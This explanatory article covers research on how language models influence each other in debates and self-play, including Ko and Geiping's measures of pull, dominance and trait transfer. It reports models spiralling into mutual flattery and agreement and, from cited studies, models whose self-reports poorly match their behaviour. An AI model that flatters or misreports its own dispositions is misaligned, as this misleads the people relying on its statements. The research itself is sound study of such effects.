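The post contrasts this conversation with the Sonnet 4.5 self-play in which one copy proposed a story. Claude keeps escalating with Kimi but breaks off with its own copy. The comparison is only loosely a swap of partners, because the version of Claude also changed, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. The Sonnet 4.5 copies also had a system prompt telling them to talk about whatever they found interesting, and they used extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it answers. Their conversation opened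 with a single full stop instead of a friendly introduction.

The opening full stop may have mattered a good deal. The copy that received it replied with a list of possible activities, including "Collaborative worldbuilding or storytelling", so the idea was already in the conversation when one of the copies suggested a story at message eight.

The opening message also affects Sonnet 4's conversations. When Zhang started two copies of it with "Hello there" under a plain assistant prompt, they argued about which of them was Claude, and the conversation didn't turn to cosmic themes. In one run, a copy gave in after two exchanges and played a grateful human asking for productivity tips for the rest of the conversation. To find out what Kimi contributed, someone would have to give Sonnet 4 the same introduction from a copy of itself and check whether the conversation still ends with talk of the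 universe laughing.

### Siblings, personas and music

Some informal pairings reveal little because the set-up suggests the ending. On *Infinite Backrooms*, a site separate from Ayrey's project of the same name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 talks to Claude Opus 4.1 after a starting prompt that describes them as "like AI siblings". After 67 turns and several gentle endings, they settle into peaceful silence and turtle emoji. Both models can end similarly with their own copies, so neither necessarily led the other there, and the prompt about family closeness probably contributed. In *Consciousness Exploration 2025 06 16 15 Y*, Grok 3 asks two other participants whether they ever feel close to understanding their own awareness. The title suggests that someone chose the topic beforehand, which makes the question less informative.

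A stronger hint of one-sided pull comes from a conversation between two versions of GPT-4o, though this is not strictly a mixed pairing. One had a persona called Fi, and the other had no persona and couldn't see Fi's description. Plain GPT-4o usually writes bullet points when talking to a copy of itself. With Fi, it wrote about breath, stillness and sanctuary, and signed off with alchemical symbols much like Fi's. This is very far from its usual endpoint, and Fi's messages are an obvious source of the change. The user who posted the exchange said that such personas are hard to produce in a test set-up but reliably reach this state once they appear. However, readers saw only one excerpt, from a point where both speakers were already writing this way.

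The most promising informal pairings come from *The Goldborg Variations*, an art project in which language models repeatedly rewrote a short piece of music, written as computer code, instead of conversing. Each model normally worked on its own previous version, with the instruction to "imbue it with your personality". In four further runs, two models took turns: GPT-5.2 with Gemini, Grok with Gemini, Claude with Grok, and Claude with Gemini.

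In the solo runs, Claude's and Grok's music code differed sharply in features that are easy to count. None of the 30 final pieces by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used synthesised speech, while all seven by Grok did. The Claude pieces ended at 146 beats per minute or less, and Grok's at 162 or more. The tempo and presence of speech in a joint piece could therefore show whose habits prevailed, but the project has only one run of each pair and doesn't report these figures for those runs. A test would need more runs, with each model making the final edit equally often, because otherwise the model that edited last could appear to have driven the convergence.

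## How can one model's pull on another be measured?

Conversations rarely have a feature as easy to compare as musical tempo. Researchers can measure how far a model's messages move from where they usually end up, or score specific habits, such as flattering the other speaker, and Ko and Geiping do both.

### From messages to endpoints

A program from the Sentence-BERT family turns each message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that serve as coordinates. A message's position depends heavily on its topic, since people and models both mention animals when they debate zoos. Ko and Geiping therefore average the embeddings of all the messages on each topic and subtract that average from each one. The result represents how a message differs from a typical message on the same topic.

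The subtraction matters for comparing endpoints from different topics, but it doesn't affect the four measures below. Each uses only the differences between endpoints on one topic, which don't change when the same amount is subtracted from every endpoint.

For two models, A and B, the measures need four endpoints per topic:

- s_A and s_B are where A and B end up in self-play.
- m_A and m_B are where A and B end up when they talk to each other.

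The straight line from s_A to s_B is the scale. A model that moves along it towards the other end is becoming more like its partner usually is.

### Pull, dominance, contraction and drift

Partnerward pull, or alpha, is the share of that line a model covers:

alpha_A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, and the vertical bars mean length. An alpha of 0 means A has not moved towards B's usual endpoint, and 1 means it has moved the full distance in that direction. A negative value means A has moved away, and a value above 1 means it has moved too far. Swapping the letters gives alpha_B.

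Dominance, or delta, compares the two pulls:

delta_A = alpha_B − alpha_A

It is positive when B moves further towards A's usual endpoint than A moves towards B's.

Contraction is the proportion by which the gap between the models has shrunk:

contraction = 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|

It is negative if the models end up further apart than in self-play.

Off-axis drift is whatever movement remains after removing the part that runs along the line:

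drift_A = |(m_A − s_A) − alpha_A × (s_B − s_A)| / |s_B − s_A|

A drift of 0.3 means that A has moved sideways by 30% of the distance between the two self-play endpoints.

For an example in two coordinates, suppose s_A is (0, 0), s_B is (10, 0), m_A is (2, 3) and m_B is (5, 3).

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A's partnerward pull | (2 × 10 + 3 × 0) / 10² | 0.2 |
| B's partnerward pull | (−5 × −10 + 3 × 0) / 10² | 0.5 |
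| A's dominance | 0.5 − 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Contraction | 1 − 3/10 | 70% |
| Off-axis drift, each model | 3/10 | 0.3 |

A has moved a fifth of the way to B's usual endpoint, and B has moved half of the way to A's. Both have also moved three units off the line, to a region where neither ends up in self-play. Pull doesn't measure this sideways movement. If the models had stayed on the line and finished at (2, 0) and (5, 0), their pull, dominance and contraction would be the same, but their drift would be zero instead of 0.3.

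### Reading the figures together

Drift has a size but no direction, so two models with a drift of 0.3 have not necessarily drifted together. Suppose B had finished at (5, −3) instead, on the opposite side of the line from A. Both pulls, the dominance and both drifts would be the same as before, but the models would now be 6.7 units apart instead of 3, and the contraction would fall from 70% to 33%. For a single topic, the measures fit together as follows:

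(1 − contraction)² = (1 − alpha_A − alpha_B)² + g²

Here g is the sideways gap between the two models, as a share of the distance between their self-play endpoints. In the original example g is zero because both models drifted the same way. With 384 coordinates, a model can drift off the line in many directions, so two unrelated drifts will usually be at roughly right angles. Drifts at right angles would give a contraction of 48% in this example.

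Contraction can also be zero when influence is strongest. If A ends exactly where B usually does and B ends where A usually does, both have an alpha of 1, but the distance between them is unchanged.

Another weakness of dominance is that A's score can be positive even when A has not attracted B. Suppose B doesn't move and A moves away from it, with an alpha of −0.3. A's dominance is then 0.3, the same as in the worked example. The word "dominance" is misleading in this case, so the score should be reported with both alphas.

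All four measures also become unstable when the self-play endpoints are close together, because each divides by the distance between them. For example, a sideways movement of 3 units gives a drift of 0.3 when the endpoints are 10 units apart and 3 when they are 1 unit apart.

Finally, the order of averaging matters. If A drifts three units up on one topic and three down on another, its average endpoint shows no drift. Ko and Geiping therefore calculate the measures for each topic and then average the results. Averaging the endpoints first would have changed which model appears dominant in 7 of their 17 pairs.

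### Trait transfer

Ko and Geiping had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judge each message to identify what a model started doing differently, since a distance between embeddings doesn't show this. The judge scored traits such as flattery, hedging and agreement with the previous message. It also divided each message among eight kinds of argumentative move, including rebuttal, concession and meta-commentary (talk about the conversation itself), and among five kinds of speech act, such as stating, asking and thanking.

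Trait transfer compares a model's scores with two different partners:

transfer from A to B = B's average score when talking to A − B's average score in self-play

If model B's flattery score averages 0.30 when it talks to a copy of itself and 0.42 when it talks to model A, the trait transfer from A to B is 0.12. Averaging this over all of A's partners gives A's overall influence on flattery. Because the scores cover every turn, trait transfer can detect flattery that appears mid-conversation and is gone by the last message.

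A second version measures the change from turns 1–3 to turns 18–20. If B's flattery rises by 0.10 in self-play but by 0.25 with A, the transfer is 0.15. This helps to show whether A makes B more flattering from the start or increasingly so as the conversation goes on.

The shares of argumentative moves can mislead because they add up to 1. If B makes the same rebuttals but doubles the length of its messages by adding meta-commentary, its share of rebuttal may halve, making it look as though A had made B less combative.

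### Imitation or reaction?

A positive transfer means that B shows more of a trait when talking with A, but B may not have copied the trait from A. For example, a partner that challenges every claim may cause B to make more concessions even if that partner makes none.

Psychologists call one common pattern of this kind complementarity. Warmth tends to elicit warmth, while dominance tends to elicit submission, according to *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026). In that study, 40 people tried to arrange an appointment with a domineering, uncooperative simulated patient, and at first they responded submissively. In one 50-turn dialogue, the two sides took turns being dominant while their levels of warmth moved together. A researcher would therefore see imitation if they measured only warmth, but the opposite if they measured only dominance.

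Some of Ko and Geiping's figures are hard to explain by imitation. Directives, which include requests, questions and challenges, make up only 5.4% of GPT-4o mini's speech acts, the second-lowest share of the six models. Yet directives make up a share of its partners' speech acts that is 4 percentage points higher than in self-play, the second-largest increase. The partners may be asking more questions because GPT-4o mini asks so few. Statements of fact or opinion also make up a smaller share of the partners' messages than in self-play, whichever of the six models they talk to. This is true even with Grok 4.1, which makes the most such statements, though its partners should make more of them if they are copying it.

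Claude Haiku 4.5 is a more ambiguous case. Its partners' share of concessions rises by 9.8 percentage points, but Haiku also concedes more than the other five models, so its partners could be copying its concessions or giving in to its challenges. Both can happen in one message. In a debate about banning cell phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two models had "actually stress-tested this consensus" or were only reinforcing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite called this a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to examine the discussion too. It reacted to Haiku's challenge by conceding the point, and it also imitated Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation.

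To separate the two, a researcher can look at what comes immediately before each response. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) does this for conversations between people and chatbots, with an index that resembles the coordination measure from the Supreme Court study:

reciprocity = P(response, given that the previous message had the trigger) − P(response, given that it did not)

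The index measures a like-for-like response when the trigger and the response are the same behavior, such as revealing something personal, and a reaction when they differ. One version of the chatbot was 36 percentage points more likely to show empathy after a user had revealed something personal. Another version showed a smaller increase, partly because it was already empathetic nearly all the time.

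The same index would suit debates between models. B is reacting to A if it concedes mostly after A's challenges, but it may be imitating A if it concedes mostly after A's concessions.

### What embeddings and word counts miss

Researchers who use embeddings don't have to decide in advance what to look for. But *Focus On Facts* (2026) points out that embedding models encode style and content in the same representation. An alpha of 0.5 could therefore mean that B has adopted A's arguments, A's habit of writing in slogans, or both.

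The embedding program may also ignore part of a long message. luciancap001's *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, quotes documentation for a sentence-embedding model that cuts off text after 256 word pieces. Ko and Geiping don't name their 384-number model, so it's unclear whether this affects their results. If it does, the measured endpoint of a long message would mostly reflect its opening, where a model often praises its partner. They repeated the analysis with a second embedding model and found broadly the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the results depend on a quirk of the first.

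Word counts are easier to interpret. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) compared eight categories of function words in conversations between models playing roles of different status. Suppose pronouns make up 1% of a principal's words when talking to another principal, and 4% of a teacher's when talking to another teacher. When the principal talks to the teacher, it counts as coordinating if its pronoun rate is closer to 4% than to 1%.

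This is the same as requiring an alpha above 0.5. A principal coordinates by going above 2.5% and a teacher by going below it, so both can coordinate only if they pass each other. In four of the six models, each speaker coordinated on an average of at least six of the eight categories, so they must have passed each other on an average of at least four. Vijjini and colleagues call this mutual coordination, but under their definition it is closer to swapping styles than to meeting in the middle.

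### What judges and questionnaires miss

A language-model judge can detect what a word list would miss, such as a concession phrased as a compliment, but its scores are useful only if its judgments are accurate. Vijjini and colleagues checked GPT-5's judgments against those of three human annotators, who agreed with it in 83% of cases on whether a speaker had been persuaded and in 80% on whether it had complied with a harmful request. That is decent agreement, but judging errors could still easily distort a real effect of only a few percentage points.

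The errors may also be systematic. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and three language-model judges rate samples of each model's behavior. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.51. Raters were supposed to judge verbosity by features such as unneeded preambles and disclaimers, but the model judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. If a judge treats length as a sign of some trait, a model that merely writes more with a new partner will appear to have acquired that trait.

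Stance questionnaires measure whether a model has changed its position, which embeddings and judges of style can miss. Two models can write in much the same way and still disagree, as Grok and some of its partners did. After each turn, Ko and Geiping asked the models to rate six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The models could see the whole conversation when they answered.

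They also had their system prompt, which described them as "intrinsically" believing one side. A steady score might therefore reflect a firm opinion or just the effect of the prompt. As a check, Ko and Geiping also asked how correct each statement was, as well as whether the model agreed with it. The answers were very similar, but this is only partly reassuring because the same model was answering with the same instructions.

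Two broader studies also give reason to doubt what models report about themselves. Contreras asked 25 models about their own habits, 30 times per question, and found an average correlation of only 0.09 between their answers and how people rated their behavior. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as far more guarded. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-reports predicted behavior poorly in 25 models. It adds that a mismatch need not make the self-report false, since a model that generally favors seeing the other person's side may sensibly not do so when that side is harmful. Neither study tested opinions about a debate topic, so stance scores could be more reliable, but a model that reports a new opinion may still argue for the old one.

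### Why endpoints can't show who moved first

In the worked example, A ends at (2, 3) and B at (5, 3). B might have moved first, with A following ten turns later, or A might have moved first, or they might have alternated in small steps. Alpha, dominance, contraction and drift are the same in each case because their formulas use only the final positions.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can hide. In its game, players chose among nine locations, where higher rewards came with a higher risk of attack by a predator. They first made 120 choices alone and then 60 in pairs, where the midpoint of the two choices decided the outcome for both. The study compared 764 people with 800 copies of Llama 3.3 70B given cautious, neutral or risk-taking personas.

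Average choices changed in much the same way for people and models after they were paired, with cautious players becoming bolder and bold players more cautious. But the individual rounds looked different. People moved more when they were further from their partner (a coefficient of −0.37), and they tended to move towards a partner who had just moved towards them (−0.15). In the models, the first effect was much weaker (−0.08) and the second was too small to detect (−0.02). The models' averages therefore converged with little sign of the mutual adjustment that produced convergence in people. All the agents were the same model with different personas, so different models might behave differently.

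Endpoints still need to be measured even when every turn is. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, applied the Supreme Court coordination measure to real conversations with ChatGPT. On function words, ChatGPT's average score was 0.068 and its users' was 0.035, so the model adapted about twice as much. Neither score rose or fell consistently over the conversation. As Blevins notes, speakers can still become more alike while coordinating at a constant rate, because small adjustments add up.

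Another approach is to ask how much one speaker's words help to predict what the other writes next. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, call their version semantic transfer entropy. For two speakers, it is:

transfer from A to B = average of [log₂ P(B's message, given both speakers' earlier messages) − log₂ P(B's message, given only B's earlier messages)]

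A's pull on B can be measured by how much A's messages help a language model predict B's next word. If the language model gives that word a probability of 1/2 with A's messages and 1/8 without them, the messages have contributed 2 bits. In 300 human conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, the persuader's messages contributed an average of 1.70 bits per token (a word or part of a word) to predicting the other person's messages. The other person's messages contributed only 0.05 bits per token to predicting the persuader's.

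This measure is directional, and it counts reactions as well as imitation, because a concession can be predictable from the challenge before it. But it doesn't show whether the speakers are becoming more alike. It also treats B's earlier messages as B's history, even if A influenced them. If B takes up a topic from A on turn 3 and keeps returning to it, much of the later repetition will count as B's own habit. An endpoint measure would still register the change.

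The measure doesn't clearly show who yields, either. Goodall and colleagues also tested it on 3,000 artificial conversations in which each speaker was either flexible or rigid. Flexible speakers had more influence on what their partners wrote. One would expect rigid partners to be harder to influence, but whether the partner was flexible or rigid made no overall difference to how much it was influenced. A shared prompt can also make A's messages help to predict B's even if neither model influences the other.

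## What did the largest controlled comparison find?

Ko and Geiping applied these measures to their 20-turn debates between a supporter and an opponent. The 20 topics ranged from the death penalty to Pokémon GO, and the system prompt set each debate in an online discussion forum. The neutral opening message on tuition-free college listed lower student debt as a benefit and the cost as a drawback, followed by a question about the other speaker's opinion.

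The mixed pairings used seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Most of these are small, cheap models, and some were already old when the study came out in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model, appears only in 10-turn self-play because the budget didn't allow more. The results may not carry over to stronger models. Lopez-Sola and colleagues have since run self-play with some newer models, including Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but they didn't pair different models.

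Two of the model names are ambiguous. Ko and Geiping list two versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash Lite) and two of Qwen (3.5 Flash and 3.5 9B), but they give one set of distance results for each name without saying which version it covers. They label their Gemini trait results Flash Lite. Comparing Gemini's endpoints with its traits therefore assumes that both come from the same version, or that the two versions behave alike.

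### How each model talks to its own copy

In self-play, most of the models developed a recognisable style late in their conversations. The examples below come from Ko and Geiping, who quote no self-play messages from Grok.

| Model | Style in self-play | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Comments on the conversation and tries to break its pattern | "I need to gently interrupt this pattern" |
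| Claude Opus 4.5 | Short, symbolic messages | "Stillness shared" |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Repeated declarations of agreement | "This consistent affirmation of our shared principles" |
| GPT-4o mini | Mutual praise with less and less new content | "I appreciate the collaborative spirit" |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Near-identical paraphrases about responsible citizenship | Many sentences beginning "When students are actively involved in" |
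| Nemotron 3 Nano | Emphatic slogans | "You've just handed me the only sentence that matters" |
| Grok 4.1 | Continued argument | The highest share of rebuttals (19%) and the lowest agreement score |
| Qwen 3.5 | Conceding a point, then rebutting it | No late example, because of technical errors |

Opus 4.5 started with a debate but ended in something close to the silence of earlier Claude models. The format made a large difference for Grok. Its self-play in the open-ended February experiment turned into word salad, but in these debates it scored highest for reasoning from logic and evidence.

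The models also differ in how much they repeat themselves. Ko and Geiping scored how much wording consecutive messages share, from 0 to 1. Conversations involving GPT, Gemini and Nemotron levelled off between about 0.67 and 0.85, while those involving Grok and Claude reached only about 0.2.

Two checks suggest that these styles come from the models and not just from the set-up. When Ko and Geiping removed the opposing roles and called both speakers "discussants", the conversations still diverged by model. When they repeated some of the self-play debates with three random seeds, each model returned to a similar region of the embedding space. They report no repeats for mixed pairings.

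#### How separate are the regions?

To show that each model has its own region, Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation. All eight models score above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini.

But any set of endpoints would pass. The average squared distance between two groups of points equals the spread of the first group, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres, so dividing it by the spread of the first group always gives at least 1. Two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that.

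The distance between centres, which can be calculated from the same figures, is more informative. Haiku's endpoints typically lie 0.55 from their own centre, and that centre is 0.57 from the nearest other centre, Gemini's. Nemotron's endpoints typically lie 0.61 from their own centre, which is 0.34 from the nearest other centre. So the regions are broad, and some of their centres are close together.

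A different test supports a weak grouping by model. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping the endpoints by model gives 0.066, which is small but higher than shuffled labels would be likely to produce. Grouping them by topic gives −0.032. In the abstract of the conference version, Ko and Geiping conclude that model identity governs where conversations end more than topic does. The comparison is somewhat biased against topic, because Ko and Geiping had already subtracted each topic's average from the embeddings.

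The word "attractor" also fits some models better than others. The spread between topics was smaller at the end than at the start for Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Qwen, so their separate conversations ended more alike. It grew for the other five models, by 31% for GPT-4.1 nano and by 159% for Opus. The starting value is identical to four decimal places for six of the models, so it probably reflects the shared opening messages rather than anything the models wrote. Haiku and Grok may therefore have recognisable styles without ending conversations on different topics the same way.

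### How much closer did the pairs get?

Across the 17 listed pairings, the two models' endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together in a mixed debate than in separate self-play. The gap narrowed most between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, by 68.0%. At the other extreme, Grok and Gemini ended up 1.3% further apart. A few pairs raise the average considerably, since the median is 17.2%.

In four pairings, the 95% interval includes zero: Grok with Gemini, Grok with Haiku, Grok with GPT-4o mini, and Nemotron with Haiku. None of Grok's results exceeds 12%. The other 13 results show clear contraction, but the intervals reflect only variation between topics, not between repeat debates by the same pair on the same topic.

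Ko and Geiping repeated the calculation with the second embedding model and found an average contraction of 26.5%. GPT-4o mini and nano again contracted the most, by 70.4%. Grok and Gemini ended 13.4% further apart, and this time the interval excludes zero. Ko and Geiping report no dominance scores for the second embedding, so the check doesn't cover which model led.

In 98 to 100% of cases, depending on the model, alpha was between 0 and 1, so the model finished between the two self-play endpoints, as measured along the line connecting them. The average alpha, weighted by pairing, is 0.46. Two partners together therefore covered about 91% of the line, but the distance between them fell by less than a quarter.

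On average, a model ended up away from the line between the two self-play endpoints by 82% of the distance between them. The partner need not have caused most of this deviation, since Ko and Geiping estimate that ordinary variation between topics would already produce 75%. Still, the deviation is large enough that mixed debates end only loosely "between" the endpoints. An alpha near one half is also weak evidence of influence on its own, because random variation in the self-play endpoints can produce it.

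### Who led whom?

Claude Haiku had the three largest leads in dominance: 0.538 over Nemotron (95% interval 0.432 to 0.639), 0.507 over GPT-4o mini (0.451 to 0.570) and 0.484 over Gemini (0.365 to 0.603). Its lead over Grok was smaller, at 0.263 (0.139 to 0.399). Its lead over Qwen was only 0.042 (−0.089 to 0.180), which is indistinguishable from no lead, although Ko and Geiping write that Haiku dominates all its partners.

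Six of the models were paired in every combination, giving 15 pairings. The table shows how far the model in each row led the model in each column. An asterisk marks a lead whose interval includes zero.

| Leader | Qwen | GPT-4o mini | Gemini | Grok | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 0.042* | 0.507 | 0.484 | 0.263 | 0.538 |
| Qwen | | 0.206 | 0.396 | 0.227, 0.264 | 0.280 |
| GPT-4o mini | | | 0.245 | 0.083* | 0.251 |
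| Gemini | | | | 0.332 | 0.157* |
| Grok | | | | | 0.035* |

The leads in all 15 pairings fit a single order: Haiku, Qwen, GPT-4o mini, Gemini, Grok, Nemotron. This ranking is inferred from Ko and Geiping's point estimates, and they don't propose it themselves. If coin tosses had decided the leads, they would have fit some consistent order about 2% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a real order, because all of a model's pairings use the same self-play endpoints, and an unusual set of endpoints could shift all its scores together.

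The 11 leads without an asterisk support a looser ranking. Haiku and Qwen take the top two places in either order, GPT-4o mini is third, and Gemini is ahead of Grok. Nemotron could be anywhere in the bottom three.

The size of a lead doesn't follow the ranking. Haiku led third-ranked GPT-4o mini by about twice as much as it led fifth-ranked Grok, and Qwen led Gemini by more than it led Grok or Nemotron. A single score for each model would therefore be better at predicting which model leads than by how much.

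#### Leading without converging

Haiku's largest lead was over Nemotron, which moved much further towards Haiku's usual endpoint than Haiku moved towards Nemotron's. But the distance between them fell by only 4%, with an interval that includes zero, so it would be misleading to say that Haiku drove convergence in this pair.

Haiku's debates with GPT-4o mini and Gemini are better candidates for one-sided pull. Haiku clearly led both, and contraction was 32% with GPT-4o mini and 37% with Gemini. Haiku's debates with Qwen look more like mutual accommodation, because contraction was 27% but neither model clearly led. The same is true of the debates between Nemotron and Gemini, where contraction was 40%. Of the 13 results with clear contraction, ten have a clear leader.

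#### The pairing that appears twice

The pairing of Qwen and Grok appears twice, once with each name first. Qwen led both times, by 0.227 and 0.264, and the contraction was similar (9.0% and 11.7%). The second listing would be a useful check if it reversed the speaking order or the roles, but Ko and Geiping don't say what changed. The two listings could also differ in which of the two versions of Qwen was used.

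This matters most for Haiku, which is named second in all five of its pairings. If the model named second always opposed the topic or always spoke second, part of Haiku's lead could come from that role. But the first-named model led in seven of the 17 results, so being named second doesn't guarantee a lead.

Qwen's high rank also needs some caution because errors from the company hosting the model prevented Ko and Geiping from describing how its self-play ended. They don't say how many conversations were affected. Every dominance score involving Qwen depends on its last self-play messages, so faulty messages there would distort all of these scores.

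#### Attracting and yielding

Haiku also moved the least towards its partners, with an average alpha of 0.266, compared with 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano. The last column below shows how far partners moved towards each model on average. It is calculated from the published scores by adding a model's own average alpha to its average dominance, with equal weight for each listed pairing.

| Model | Average alpha | 95% interval | Partners' average alpha |
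|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.235–0.298 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.326–0.388 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.402–0.483 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.484–0.551 | 0.33 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.491–0.586 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.554–0.623 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 nano (one partner) | 0.665 | 0.586–0.742 | 0.30 |

The models that attracted their partners most were mostly the ones that moved least. People behaved differently in the study of telephone calls, which found consistent leaders but no consistent followers. Even Haiku moved about a quarter of the distance to its partners' endpoints, and the meaning of its messages varied more in mixed debates than in self-play.

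Ko and Geiping call GPT-4.1 nano especially malleable, but they paired it only with GPT-4o mini, another small model from the same company. GPT-4o mini led by 0.364 (0.209 to 0.514). Nano might be less malleable with other partners. Their conclusion instead uses GPT-4o mini as the example of a malleable model. This is hard to reconcile with their scores, since its alpha is in the middle of the range and it clearly led Gemini, Nemotron and nano.

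The top of the ranking is more certain than the middle. A separate comparison by Ko and Geiping used four measures of how strongly each model draws its partners towards its own endpoint. Haiku came first on all four. Gemini came last on the two that use the full embeddings, behind Grok and Nemotron, although it leads both models in the pairings above.

### Different models spread different habits

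An endpoint combines everything about a message, so a model with less influence overall than its partner may still pass on a particular habit. The next table shows the average change in a partner's behaviour from its self-play. Meta-commentary, or talk about the conversation itself, is measured as a share of the argumentative moves. Flattery and assertiveness are scored from 0 to 1, and agreement from −1 to 1.

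| Model | Partners' meta-commentary | Partners' flattery | Partners' assertiveness | Partners' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | +0.151 | −0.040 | −0.118 | −0.076 |
| Qwen 3.5 | +0.003 | +0.097 | +0.056 | −0.109 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.002 | +0.080 | +0.007 | +0.060 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | +0.021 | +0.116 | −0.012 | +0.039 |
| Grok 4.1 | +0.025 | −0.041 | +0.111 | −0.278 |
| Nemotron | +0.035 | −0.020 | +0.244 | +0.167 |

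Nemotron ranks last by endpoints but first, by a wide margin, in spreading assertiveness. Its partners pressed their points harder than they did with copies of themselves, while partners of Haiku, the overall leader, pressed theirs less than they did with their own copies.

Haiku's strength is meta-commentary. In self-play, no other model used meta-commentary for more than about 12% of its moves, so the rise of 15 percentage points among Haiku's partners means that they more than doubled their share on average. The increase also built up over time. From the first three turns to the last three, partners' meta-commentary grew by 16 percentage points more with Haiku than in self-play.

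Gemini Flash Lite increased its partners' flattery the most, followed by Qwen and GPT-4o mini. These three models also flatter the most, while the other three all reduced their partners' flattery. The partners seem to be imitating the flattery, or at least returning compliments. Ko and Geiping give no intervals for the trait scores, so the gap between Gemini's 0.116 and Qwen's 0.097 may be due to chance.

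A model's general score also doesn't show whether it will lead in a particular pair. Gemini has a slightly larger average effect on flattery than Qwen, but when the two talked to each other, Qwen drew Gemini towards Qwen's level of appreciativeness. Qwen also led Gemini when measured by endpoints.

Haiku made its partners more likely to describe themselves as AIs, use bold type and write as if the conversation were ending, even when they rarely did so in self-play. By the end, they also expressed more gratitude and less flattery than their self-play would predict, perhaps because they were thanking Haiku and saying goodbye.

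### Two debates in detail

The debate about banning phones in schools is the better of Ko and Geiping's two case studies of transfer. After Gemini praised Haiku for asking whether their agreement was real, Haiku described the whole exchange as a pattern in which Gemini stated a position, Haiku complicated it, Gemini incorporated the complication, and the discussion became more abstract. Gemini accepted this description too, and wrote that its way of integrating Haiku's points had led them into "increasingly elevated and aspirational territory".

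When Gemini talks to a copy of itself, it mostly repeats how much the two speakers agree, so its analysis of the conversation plausibly came from Haiku. But Gemini picked up this habit by agreeing with Haiku, as it usually does with its copy, and its tendency to validate whatever it reads may have made Haiku's style easy to adopt. A partner that kept arguing, like Grok, might have answered the same remarks by returning to the subject of phones.

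The second case is a debate about school uniforms between Gemini and GPT-4o mini. Gemini begins with mild praise, GPT-4o mini thanks it, and the compliments grow until hardly any argument remains. Gemini calls its partner's dedication "truly inspiring", and GPT-4o mini repeats the phrase. Ko and Geiping present this as flattery that Gemini induced.

Self-play makes that doubtful, because GPT-4o mini's debate with its own copy about medical marijuana also ended in repeated thanks and praise. Its average flattery score is 0.516, almost the same as Gemini's 0.518. The transcript shows which model paid the first compliment, but GPT-4o mini would probably have ended up exchanging compliments with a copy of itself too, though Gemini may have supplied the wording.

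### Closer in style, apart in opinion

In self-play without assigned roles, the models' stated opinions settled at different levels on the five-point scale instead of moving to an extreme. Averaged over the topics, Grok's opinions stayed on the supportive side and Haiku's stayed below the midpoint of 3.

In mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen generally moved towards neutral answers, whether they had started as supporters or opponents. Sometimes GPT went further and became more supportive of the view it was supposed to oppose. Its partner may have persuaded it, or it may have stopped following its assigned role and returned to the opinion it gives without one.

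Grok remained strongly supportive throughout. Ko and Geiping note that its messages grew similar to the other side's while the opinions stayed apart. By their own measures, the similarity was limited, because the distance between the final messages hardly shrank even though Grok moved about halfway along the line towards its partners' usual endpoints.

Grok therefore ranks near the bottom by endpoints but near the top in keeping its opinion. Its partners also agreed with it less than they agreed with their own copies, by 0.278 on the two-point range, the largest drop any model caused. A researcher who measured only style would class Grok among the models that yield, while one who used only the questionnaire would class it as the model that yields least.

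## Could the same figures appear without any influence?

An alpha of 0.5 suggests that a model has moved halfway toward its partner. To check this, a researcher needs a null baseline, the value alpha would take if the partners had no influence on each other. This baseline is often well above zero.

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave copies of a Qwen model the same ten-question personality test twice and added up the changes in five trait scores, ignoring whether each score rose or fell. Copies that did nothing between the two tests still changed by about 1.2 points in one scenario and 1.0 in the other. The model's answers are partly random, and random changes add up instead of cancelling out when direction is ignored.

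In the main experiment, eight copies spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget, talking in pairs within two separate groups that had different briefing documents. Their test scores changed by 0.917 and 0.912 points more than those of copies that had the same documents but no conversation. Most of this extra change also appeared when copies wrote a similar amount alone (0.688 and 0.713 points). The remaining differences between talking and writing alone (0.230 and 0.200) could be due to chance, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect of the partners. The copies' statements of their beliefs clearly became more alike within each group when they talked, but not when they wrote alone.

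Ko and Geiping compare mixed debates with self-play rather than with no debate. This accounts for changes that any long debate would produce, but their alpha has a different problem.

### Why alpha is not zero

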